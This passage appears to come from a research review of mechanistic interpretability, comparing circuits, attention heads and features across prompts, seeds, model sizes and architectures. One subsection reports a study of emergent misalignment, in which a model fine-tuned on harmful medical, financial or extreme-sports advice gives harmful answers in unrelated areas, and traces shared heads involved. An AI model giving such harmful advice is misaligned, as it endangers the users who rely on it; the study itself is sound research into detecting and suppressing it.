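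In the four models above 70 million parameters, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Those that appeared in all five recovered much less, from 67% in the 160-million-parameter model to 14% in the largest. The connections found in all five still included most of the known copying mechanism, in which previous-token heads feed induction heads. Connections found in only one condition mostly involved heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

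Repeated searches on the same band also found different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in the circuits from all three samples. But a circuit from one sample worked about as well on another sample's test prompts as on those from its own sample. Much of the variation between bands therefore seems to reflect which of several workable circuits the search happened to find.

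The researchers repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, and circuits again transferred well between bands, with an efficiency of 94% to 99%. This result does not conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding of two groups of templates for the same task, because every prompt here had the same grammatical structure.

### What counts as part of the circuit

The result of a transfer test also depends on which connections researchers leave active. Suppose a head sends its output to three later components, and the search selected only one of those connections. An edge-level test keeps only the selected connection, while a source-level test keeps all three because the head is in the circuit.

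The source-level test can make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions scored about 12% accuracy on the edge-level test and about 97% on the source-level test. The source-level test switches on many of the connections that were supposed to differ between circuits, so good transfer is much weaker evidence that the selected connections do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore recommends edge-level scores as the main measure.

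### Swapping activations between prompts

The interchange test is a form of activation patching and does not depend on a circuit. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position in one layer from a prompt with rare words and patched it into a prompt with common words. The swap succeeded if the model then produced the target from the rare-word prompt.

In the models with more than 70 million parameters, at least 94% of swaps between bands succeeded at the best layer. This success rate was within 0.4 percentage points of the rate for swaps within a band. Swaps never succeeded in the first three layers, so the test does not give a positive result at every layer.

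However, the swap usually worked best in a late layer, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model. By then, the model may already have computed the answer, and the swap would just carry it over. The test shows that the late layers use the same format for rare and common words, but it gives less evidence of how the model computed the answer. The model's prediction did settle later for rare words (78% to 90% of the model's depth) than for common ones (61% to 72%).

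### Could the tests have found a difference?

A test of transfer is informative only if it can also detect poor transfer, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. One token at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a table memorised in training.

Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling attention heads impaired copying but not recall, and disabling MLP blocks did the reverse. This confirmed, without any circuit search, that the two rules used different parts. The researchers then ran the same procedure as before on these six models:

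| | Same rule, different samples | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy of the borrowed circuit | 99.9% | 58% |

Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct. The researchers acknowledge that it might miss naturally occurring mechanisms in a large pretrained model, which may be less clearly separated.

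### When a different circuit means a different computation

These studies disagree less than they appear to. Wu and colleagues showed that different templates lead to different sets of connections, but they tested whether the circuits could replace one another for only one pair of prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows that circuits with an overlap below 0.4 can do nearly the same job. Low overlap between templates is therefore weak evidence that a model uses different algorithms for them. The same caution applies to comparisons between text and image versions of a task.

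High overlap between the circuits found for two prompt templates does not prove that the model uses the same mechanism for both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues in which the same attention head kept its general role in indirect object identification but carried different internal signals in different templates.

Failed transfer is stronger evidence of a difference because it concerns what the circuits do. The evidence is strongest when transfer fails in both directions, since a difference in circuit size could explain a failure in only one. Even then, the method used to find the circuits could be the cause. Each circuit in Rai and colleagues' comparisons contains the top 5% of connections, and a search can leave out a connection that matters little for the original prompts but a lot for others. If transfer still fails with larger circuits and a different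 search method, the search is a much less likely explanation.

A circuit that works on two kinds of prompt may contain a separate mechanism for each, as the mixed circuits do, so successful transfer does not prove that the model uses the same mechanism for both. Researchers can reduce the chance of mixing mechanisms by finding each circuit on one narrow kind of prompt, keeping it small and using an edge-level test.

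The evidence suggests that the effect of rewording a prompt depends on what changes. Replacing common words with rare ones, or rewording an instruction, mostly gives circuits that differ no more, or only slightly more, than those found by repeating the same search. Changing the grammar, the number of people or the position of the relevant fact more often gives circuits that fail on each other's prompts. No study has yet applied the full set of tests, including a positive control, to ordinary paraphrases.

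### The same judgement in two answer formats

Prompts can also differ in the form of answer they require. In an example from Feldhus and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

They looked for the source of such inconsistencies in five models and five grading tasks. For each task, they found one circuit for ratings and another for category answers such as "Yes" or "No". They call the part shared by both circuits the "latent evaluator" and propose that it forms the judgement, which the other parts then turn into the requested kind of answer. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, the two circuits shared three attention heads, while nine others were only in the rating circuit and five only in the category circuit.

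To test this account, they saved the shared components' activations while a model gave a text a high rating, then inserted those activations into a run on a category prompt that the model would normally answer negatively. If the shared components carry the judgement, the answer should become positive. In Qwen2.5-7B, it did in at least 99% of cases on four tasks and in 66% on the fifth, which used restaurant and business reviews.

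The other four models were much less responsive. In 16 of the 19 combinations of model and task that Feldhus and colleagues could test, fewer than half of the answers changed. They attribute this mainly to the parts of the model that produce the answer, which may not be able to use a pattern taken from a rating prompt. When they ran the test in reverse, the average rating usually rose a little, but the most likely rating seldom reached 4 or 5.

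Feldhus and colleagues acknowledge that a failed transfer could equally mean that the shared components represent the judgement differently in each format. They favour their own explanation because steering the same components along a single direction still changed the models' answers. The idea that one judgement lies behind both formats is thus well supported for Qwen2.5-7B and plausible but unsettled for the other models. Where it holds, a model that gives inconsistent grades may be judging consistently and failing only at the last step.

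### Grouping prompts before the search

Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts for which a model uses the same circuit, but researchers do not know in advance which prompts those are. Rai and colleagues tried to find out by calculating attribution scores for each prompt, grouping prompts with similar scores, and searching for one circuit per group.

Grouping the prompts worked well when the differences were large. In mixtures of different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits did not transfer in either direction, between 87% and 100% of prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with the 50% expected from random grouping. In four of the seven pairs, the circuits found for these groups showed a clear division between the variants.

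For pairs that transferred in one or both directions, the groups were not consistently better than random splits. Researchers can therefore use grouping to spot a major difference in mechanism, but they still need transfer tests to detect the more common partial differences.

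## Comparisons of a few models that differ in a known way

Two released models usually differ in size, design and training data, so if a circuit appears in only one of them, any of these differences could be responsible. Some researchers therefore compare models that differ in one known respect. The smallest such difference is the random seed, a number that determines a model's initial parameters. If a finding does not hold for the same model trained from a new seed, there is little reason to expect it to hold for another developer's model.

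### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in 36 Pythia models, with nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All 36 learned from the same data, and their developers saved copies of them, called checkpoints, during training. At 16 checkpoints, Trott gave each model sentences from ten English stories and calculated a score for every head:

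previous-token attention = average weight that each token gives to the token just before it

If the second, third and fourth tokens of a sentence give their predecessors weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the head scores 0.8.

At all four sizes, the highest score began to rise steeply at around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the highest score. In larger models, this score began rising slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak. The scores of two models of the same size but different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99 over training, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes.

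These correlations slightly overstate the agreement, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The timing is also approximate, since the checkpoints before the rise are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000. Even so, the rise begins within the same narrow range of steps in models that differ almost thirtyfold in size, which is a clear match on Trott's developmental axis.

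The match on the positional axis was much weaker. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. Positions varied even more between models of different sizes. Trott did not test the functional axis, which would have required disabling the heads to see what the models use them for.

### Heads that help with ambiguous words

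Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar pattern for heads that seem to help a model interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb", which means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the word that determines its meaning. They also measured how well the model separates the meanings by testing whether distances between its vectors for "lamb" in different sentences predict people's ratings of how related the meanings are.

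In nine seeds of Pythia-14M, attention to the disambiguating word changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

These may largely be the heads that Trott measured. In the sentences used for the seed comparison, the disambiguating word comes directly before the ambiguous one, so a head that always attends to the previous token would also score highly. Rivière and Trott tested for this in the main version of Pythia-14M with phrases that separate the two words, such as "friendly sort of lamb". One of their two candidate heads still attended to "friendly", but the other now attended mostly to "of". Disabling the two heads impaired disambiguation more than disabling two other heads in the same layer. But they ran these checks only on the main version, so the nine seeds add little evidence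 about disambiguation beyond what Trott had found for previous-token heads.

### Which heads come back after retraining

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured stability for every head instead of for one type. They trained 26 small GPT-style designs with 2 to 12 layers. They trained the 12-layer designs from five seeds each and the others from 50. For each head in one copy of a model, they did the following:

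1. Record the head's attention weights on 100 prompts.
2. Compare these with the weights of every head in the same layer of another copy, and keep the highest cosine similarity.
3. Average the result over all the other copies.

In one eight-layer design, the average score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. The drop was larger in deeper designs, and the least stable layer in the 8- and 12-layer designs was usually 40% to 80% of the way through the model. When Bali and colleagues compared each head with heads in every layer, the scores rose only slightly. The best match for most heads was still at a similar depth, which is a partial match on the positional axis.

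The method may explain part of the drop in the middle layers. Heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours, so each has several candidates for a close match, while the more distinct heads in the middle layers have fewer. Either way, it is hard to find the counterpart of a particular middle-layer head in a retrained model.

Stability also depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. Bali and colleagues compared Adam with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at each step. AdamW gave clearly more stable heads in the deeper models, with almost no effect on how well the models predicted text.

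The residual stream was more stable than the heads that feed into it, but it is hard to say how much more. Bali and colleagues compared heads by cosine similarity and the residual stream by CKA, which can be high even for untrained networks.

A new seed can also change what a model predicts. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of models with different seeds converge early in training, then diverge, and later slowly converge again. The smaller models' predictions never converged again. Seed comparisons of very small models may therefore understate how much larger models agree.

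The seed may sometimes even change the algorithm a model learns. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites a study in which two models trained from different initial parameters developed qualitatively different circuits for modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock), though later work disputes this example.

### One model fine-tuned in three harmful ways

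Fine-tuned versions of one model have even more in common than models trained from different seeds, because they share their initial parameters and most of their training. Researchers can compare their attention heads by number, since head 1 of layer 21 in every version was fine-tuned from the same original head.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used such versions to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow area also gives harmful answers in unrelated areas. They cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found similar directions for misalignment in separately fine-tuned models and suppressed the behaviour across models. Different components could produce similar directions, so Haseeb and Tahir looked for the attention heads involved.

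They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. For each of the three versions, they then took these steps:

1. Calculate a misalignment direction, the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts.
2. Run the original model with one head's output replaced by that head's output in the misaligned version, and measure how far this moves the activations at layer 23 towards the direction.
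3. Repeat this for all 368 heads in earlier layers, and select the five with the largest effect.

Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five for all three versions, and any two versions had an overlap of 3/7 = 0.43. If the heads had been chosen at random, the expected number common to all three lists would be about 0.001. Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because all three versions inherited their heads from the same model. Haseeb and Tahir also calculated all three directions from the same set of answers, which the medical version had written.

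To test whether the heads contribute to the behaviour, they let each version answer nine other prompts while they replaced the outputs of its five selected heads with those of the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table gives the share of answers that were misaligned but coherent:

| Version | No replacement | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
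|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly matter in the financial and sports versions. In the medical version, they did better than random heads by 10.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2). Some misalignment remained in every version, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

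Haseeb and Tahir also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one version into another, and measured how much this changed the preference for fixed misaligned answers over aligned ones. The borrowed outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect of the version's own. The heads therefore match at least partly on the functional axis, as well as in position. A useful further control would borrow the outputs from a version trained on good medical advice. If those also shifted the preference, the heads might carry something common to all fine-tuning on advice.

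Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that, because their models share a base model, they do not know whether the same heads would recur in other architectures or training seeds. An exact match seems unlikely, given how much positions vary between Pythia seeds.

### The same design at different sizes

In an early study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits across Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints each. The tasks were indirect object identification, greater-than, subject-verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

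As in Trott's study, the timing was similar across model sizes. Most models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, which is also when Trott saw the previous-token heads that induction heads rely on. Name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, just before or along with the ability to pick the right name. Tigges and colleagues note that earlier research on other models found induction heads forming between 2 and 5 billion tokens, so the timing does not seem specific to Pythia.

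Larger models did not always learn faster. On indirect object identification, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that learning speed is limited by how quickly the necessary attention heads form.

The individual heads were less stable than the algorithm. In Pythia-160M, a head that did a certain job at one point in training could later do it more weakly or stop doing it, without the model getting worse at the task. Larger models also needed larger circuits. In Trott's terms, the circuits matched on the functional, developmental and relational axes, although the heads that filled each role changed.

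Copy suppression heads, which lower the logits of words that the model is already about to repeat, behaved differently in the Pythia models than in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small, they lower the logit of the right name and so make the model worse at the task. In the Pythia models, both names already have high logits by the time these heads act. The heads mainly lower the logit of the wrong name, because it has occurred twice, and so help the model.

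Tigges and colleagues looked for types of attention head that researchers had already described in other models. This method works well for confirming that a known algorithm recurs, but is less suited to finding an additional mechanism that only the larger models have.

Rivière and Trott compared Pythia-14M with Pythia-410M and found heads in the larger model, but not the smaller one, that attended to the disambiguating word regardless of its position or whether it was a noun or a verb. Disabling the selected heads had about 30 times less effect in the larger model, perhaps because several of its 384 heads do overlapping work. A larger model may therefore have a more general version of a small model's mechanism, and that version may be harder to detect by disabling single heads.

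### Models from different families

Models from different families usually differ in several respects at once, so comparing them can show that they work differently but not why. Bhardia and colleagues (2026) examined how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare two numbers. The Qwen models shared a localised circuit, while models from other families carried the information earlier and more diffusely. A description of the Qwen circuit would therefore be a poor guide to where to look in the other families.

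*What, Where, and How* (2026) found a difference in the same direction for programming code. The layers that represent the structure of code come early in a DeepSeek model and late in a Qwen model. Two results are too few to establish that processing generally happens late in Qwen models, but they show that relative depth does not carry over reliably between families.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compares the parts of two models' circuits directly. It matches connections by pairing features whose activity is correlated across the models.

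| Models compared | Overlap on modular arithmetic | Overlap on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B and Llama-70B | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Pythia and Llama | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 and Llama | 0.68 | 0.49 |

The order is plausible, since the two sizes of one family overlap most, but the figures are surprisingly high. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the items for a single model, its circuits overlapped by only 0.56 on average. Four of the six pairs from different families overlap more than that. The tasks and methods differ, but the pairing method may also match features too readily. The table has only one pair from within a family, so it is weak evidence that models from the same family generally overlap more.

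### A transformer and a model without attention

Mamba is a language model design with no attention heads. In each layer, a short convolution mixes each token's information with that of the few tokens before it. The layer then processes the tokens in order, updating a running state that can carry information to later tokens. If a mechanism occurs in both Mamba and a transformer, attention heads cannot be essential to it.

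*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M. Both models were trained on the same dataset and use the same tokenizer.

Earlier studies had compared individual neurons in models of the same design trained from different seeds. One of these, by Gurnee and colleagues, found that the neurons that recurred tended to lie in nearby layers. This approach does not suit Mamba, which has no close equivalent of a transformer's MLP neurons. Wang, Ge and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models and compared the features. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activity over a million tokens correlated with it most strongly. They then repeated the search in other places to see how much agreement to expect:

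| Where they searched for a match | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random features | Below 0.20 |

In the table, retraining the autoencoders on the same model already lowers the average by 0.194 from a perfect score of 1. A new seed lowers it by a further 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.044 more. More than half of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba therefore comes from the autoencoders. The 0.044 attributed to architecture may be slightly too low, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and so twice as many features to search for a good match.

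Neurons matched much less well. With the same method, the average correlation between Pythia's neurons and their closest matches in Mamba was 0.291, compared with 0.078 for random neurons.

Features in Pythia also usually had their best match at about the same relative depth in Mamba. For example, the best match for a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 layers was usually around layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

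The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word, part of a word or punctuation mark. More complex features usually had lower correlations, even when both features in a pair shared a theme, because one might respond more strongly to certain examples than the other. A low correlation is therefore not good evidence that a feature exists in only one architecture, and Wang, Ge and colleagues could not identify any feature that did. Their method compares only when features are active, not whether matching features have the same effect on the output, so it covers only part of the functional axis.

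Wang, Ge and colleagues examined function more directly for induction by patching activations in Mamba. When a transformer processes "Marie Curie won", a previous-token head stores "Marie" at the position of "Curie". They found that in Mamba, the convolution in layer 17 combines the two words one position later, at "won", and writes them into the running state. When "Marie" reappears, the model retrieves "Curie" from that state.

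Both models therefore store the first word with the one that followed it, and use the first word to look up the second. The circuits match on the functional axis and partly on the relational one, because the steps occur in the same order but in different kinds of component. Wang, Ge and colleagues do not know why Mamba delays the storage by one token. They compared the circuits by hand and did not calculate the circuits' similarity.

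### Shared circuits in vision models

The comparison with Mamba used separate autoencoders for each model and matched their features afterwards. An alternative is to train one dictionary on several models together, so that each feature has the same meaning in all of them from the start. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) did this for vision models and found shared features ranging from colours and textures to object parts and whole objects.

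A shared feature might still play no part in one model's decisions. Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, therefore extended the approach from features to circuits. Their tool, Universal Circuits, covers many layers of two models at once and learns to reproduce the models' outputs using sparse features. For each image class, such as "rabbit", they found the features each model's circuit needs and kept only those that both circuits use.

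In both models, a few hundred shared features typically retained 89% to 98% of the full circuit's classification accuracy. Hundreds of other features were present in both models but necessary for only one model's circuit. Two models can thus represent the same concept but rely on it to different degrees when they classify an image.

This tests the functional axis more strongly than comparing when features are active, because the shared features have to produce the right classifications. The percentages are relative to the accuracy of the full circuits, so they exclude any accuracy lost in building those circuits. Training one tool on both models may also favour solutions that use shared features, even where each model alone has a simpler explanation. Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues also transferred a class from one model to another without further training the receiving model, which would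 be hard to explain if the shared features existed only in the tool.

### Do features recur more than circuits?

Researchers' early impression was that features carried over between models better than circuits did. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that, by 2024, studies with sparse autoencoders had found very similar features in models of different designs and sizes, while the results for circuits were mixed.

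The newer figures measure different things, even though they seem to agree. The average best correlation of 0.681 between Pythia and Mamba comes from searching about 590,000 features for each match, and partial agreement counts toward it. The overlap of 0.43 between the misaligned versions of Qwen counts only heads in exactly the same place. Counting features this strictly would make them look less universal too.

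Comparing results within one study is safer. Wang, Ge and colleagues used the same method for features and neurons, and the features matched much better. Universal Circuits also narrows the gap between features and circuits, because circuits made of shared features recur well in the pairs of vision models tested. How well a circuit recurs may therefore depend a great deal on whether researchers describe it as a set of features or a list of heads.

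The evidence here on directions comes only from fine-tuned versions of one model. These versions inherit the same activation space, so researchers can use a direction from one version in another without changing it. Models trained from different seeds do not share coordinates, so researchers have to fit a map between them before transferring a direction.

For circuits made of heads, how much recurs depends on how the models differ. Both studies that examined the order of a circuit's steps found the same order in the models they compared, which were different sizes of Pythia, and Pythia and Mamba. Relative depth matched at least roughly between models trained from different random seeds and between Pythia and Mamba, but not between DeepSeek and Qwen. Exact positions matched only in versions fine-tuned from the same model. Someone looking for a known circuit in a new model family should therefore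 search all the layers for heads that do the same job, instead of starting from the layer where the original study found them.

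## Surveys that retest published findings on many models

Comparing two or three models can show that a finding recurs, but not how often. Some researchers have therefore run surveys, in which they test a published finding on ten or more models.

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) retested three methods for changing a model's behaviour while it runs: DoLa, function vectors and task vectors. Each method relies on an assumption about how language models work internally. The original studies had tried them on only a handful of models, while Da Silva and colleagues tested up to 36, from 14 families by their count.

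### DoLa: comparing late and early layers

DoLa is meant to make a model's answers more truthful. It assumes that the later layers gradually add factual knowledge. A true answer should then gain more probability between an early layer and the last one than a popular misconception does. DoLa uses the logit lens to read the model's prediction at each layer, and chooses each token as follows:

1. Find the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one.
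2. Discard tokens that have a very low probability at the final layer.
3. Divide each remaining token's final probability by its early probability, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. The final layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.4 and "Canberra" 0.3, while the early layer gives them 0.2 and 0.05. Dividing each word's final probability by its early one gives 2 for "Sydney" and 6 for "Canberra", so DoLa chooses "Canberra".

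The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model prefers the one true answer to the false ones:

| Model | MC1 without DoLa | MC1 with DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
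| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The original study had reported results only for Llama 1 models, on which DoLa turned out to work best. The smallest differences are unreliable. For example, the paper's appendix gives a rise from 0.355 to 0.373 for Qwen 2 7B instead of a fall. On a second benchmark, which tests factual accuracy in news text, DoLa raised Llama 1's accuracy from 58% to 63% and lowered Pythia's from 51% to 48%. The other models changed by at most one point. These are the best results from a search over DoLa's settings, so they probably overstate its benefit.

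To find out why DoLa failed, Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers across layers. Both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, which conflicts with the assumption that knowledge builds up gradually. This would also explain why DoLa so often made no difference. If the early layer gives "Sydney" and "Canberra" each a probability of 0.001, and the final layer gives them 0.4 and 0.3, the ratios of final to early probability are 400 and 300, so the wrong answer, "Sydney", stays ahead.

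The early layers may still contain factual knowledge that the logit lens cannot read. Nadaf (2026) found in *Steerable but Not Decodable* that steering could produce the right answer even when the lens did not show it at any middle layer. But DoLa relies on the same lens, so it could not use such knowledge either.

The survey also found a scoring error in the original study, which scored multi-token answers by adding up the logarithms of the ratios without first rescaling them into probabilities. The values were all positive, so longer answers scored higher, and in several cases the true answer was the longest. With the original scoring, DoLa would have appeared to improve MC1 in six of the ten models, including Mistral and OLMo. A survey that reused the original code could therefore have confirmed an improvement that was partly due to this error.

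### Function vectors and task vectors

A language model can often learn a task from worked examples in its prompt (in-context learning). For example, given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", it will probably continue with "Lima". Function vectors and task vectors are two ways to compress the examples into a single vector, which should make the model do the task without examples in the prompt.

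Researchers compute a function vector in three steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts with ten examples each, and average the output of every attention head.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. Then replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
3. Add together the average outputs of the heads that helped most.

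They then add this vector to the residual stream at one layer of a prompt without examples. This method assumes that a small number of heads carry the task information. Task vectors do not need that assumption. Researchers take the residual stream at one layer of a prompt with five examples and use it to overwrite the same layer's residual stream in a prompt with none.

Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, such as naming capitals, forming the past tense and translating words. For each pair of model and task, they divided the accuracy with the vector by the accuracy with five examples. If a model gets 80% with examples and 72% with the vector, it reaches 90% of its five-example performance. The table gives the share of pairs that passed each threshold:

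| Share of five-example performance | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, after a search | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

Even after the search, function vectors fell short of the 90% threshold in almost half of the pairs. The true share may be higher, because the search scored every setting on the same 50 word pairs used for the final result. It tried eight numbers of heads and eight strengths at every layer, or 2,048 settings for a model with 32 layers, so some of the best scores were probably due to luck.

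The assumption that a few heads are enough held for GPT-J, the model the original study of function vectors examined in most detail. For naming capitals, a vector built from 2 of its 448 heads worked nearly as well as any larger one. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector did not work until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. The number of heads needed also depended on the task. Translating from English generally required more heads than translating into English.

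### The search for a cause

Da Silva and colleagues found no design feature that explained why the methods worked in some models and not in others. They compared the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size, attention type, activation function, context length and several other features. Gemma 2 9B behaved unusually under the logit lens, possibly because it was trained partly to imitate a larger model.

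They also suspected a second stage of pretraining, which many recent models go through. But OLMo's correct and incorrect answers already rose together early in the first stage, and the second stage made no significant difference. Because this test covered only one model, they consider the question open.

The survey did not find a cause, which is unsurprising because released models differ in so many ways at once. Even instruction tuning, in which developers train a model to follow instructions, had no consistent effect. Function vectors worked better on average in instruction-tuned models, while task vectors worked worse.

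A method can also succeed in two models for different reasons. Nadaf tested function vectors in six models from three families, and steering worked equally well in all three. The vectors greatly changed the logit lens output at the middle layers in Mistral but changed it very little in Llama and Gemma.

### Which heads matter for in-context learning

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, were once the leading explanation of in-context learning. Much of the evidence that they cause it came from models with one to three layers and no MLP blocks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with the heads that make up function vectors in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

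Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads and function vector heads in turn and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. In all 12 models, disabling function vector heads lowered accuracy more than disabling induction heads did, and the difference was greater in larger models. Some heads score highly on both measures, so they repeated the test while sparing the top 2% of heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads.

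The earlier research had also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads did matter more than function vector heads in most of the models. The original result may therefore hold for long texts but not for learning from examples, although researchers called both "in-context learning".

Induction heads thus recur in many models, though they do not always have the role that researchers first attributed to them. But 11 of the survey's 12 models are Pythia or GPT-2 models, so it is weaker evidence about newer designs.

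### Massive activations

In many language models, a few activation values are at least 1,000 times larger than the typical value. An earlier study, mainly of LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, concluded that these "massive activations" act as constants that the model needs. Replacing them with their average did not hurt the model's performance, but setting them to zero ruined it.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on 18 models, 17 of which had massive activations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Some of their results on Wikipedia text were:

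| Model | Unchanged | Set to average | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9.79 | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 6.90 | 172 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.49 | 5.52 |

Replacing the values with their average was harmless in all 17 models, which confirms that part of the claim. Setting them to zero multiplied perplexity by several hundred or more in six models and by 10 to 25 in three. In the other eight, perplexity rose by less than 12% or not at all.

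In the Gemma 3 family, the 4B model depends heavily on its massive activations, while the smaller and larger models hardly do. Testing only one size would have given the wrong impression of the others, so it can be worth testing several sizes from one family.

The results also depended on small details of the input. Three older Gemma models had massive activations only when the text began with the special token that marks its start. The earlier study left this token out by default, so its standard procedure would have missed the massive activations in these models.

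### Planning a rhyme

One finding that held up fairly well is about how models write rhyming couplets. Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model often chose another rhyme and changed the words leading up to it. But they had only a few examples from one model, whose weights are not public.

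Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested for such planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used two main tests:

- **Steering:** They computed a steering vector from lines with two different rhymes, such as "pain" and "sick", added it at a single token near the end of the first line, and checked whether the second line took the new rhyme.
- **Regeneration:** They removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply a new last word. If it still fits the missing rhyme more often than chance, the rest of the second line must have prepared for that rhyme.

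All 23 models passed the regeneration test. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, as well as the words leading up to it. In a separate test with questions, steering towards a different noun shifted all 23 models' choice between "a" and "an" before the noun appeared. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

The location of the plan did not generalise as well. Steering at the line break, where the Anthropic researchers had found the plan, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a similar result with different methods and more than ten models from three families. Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, and were more accurate in larger models of all three families. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from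 a couplet with another rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the other rhyme in 63% of attempts, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Probe results alone would have wrongly suggested that large models in general rely on a plan stored at the line break.

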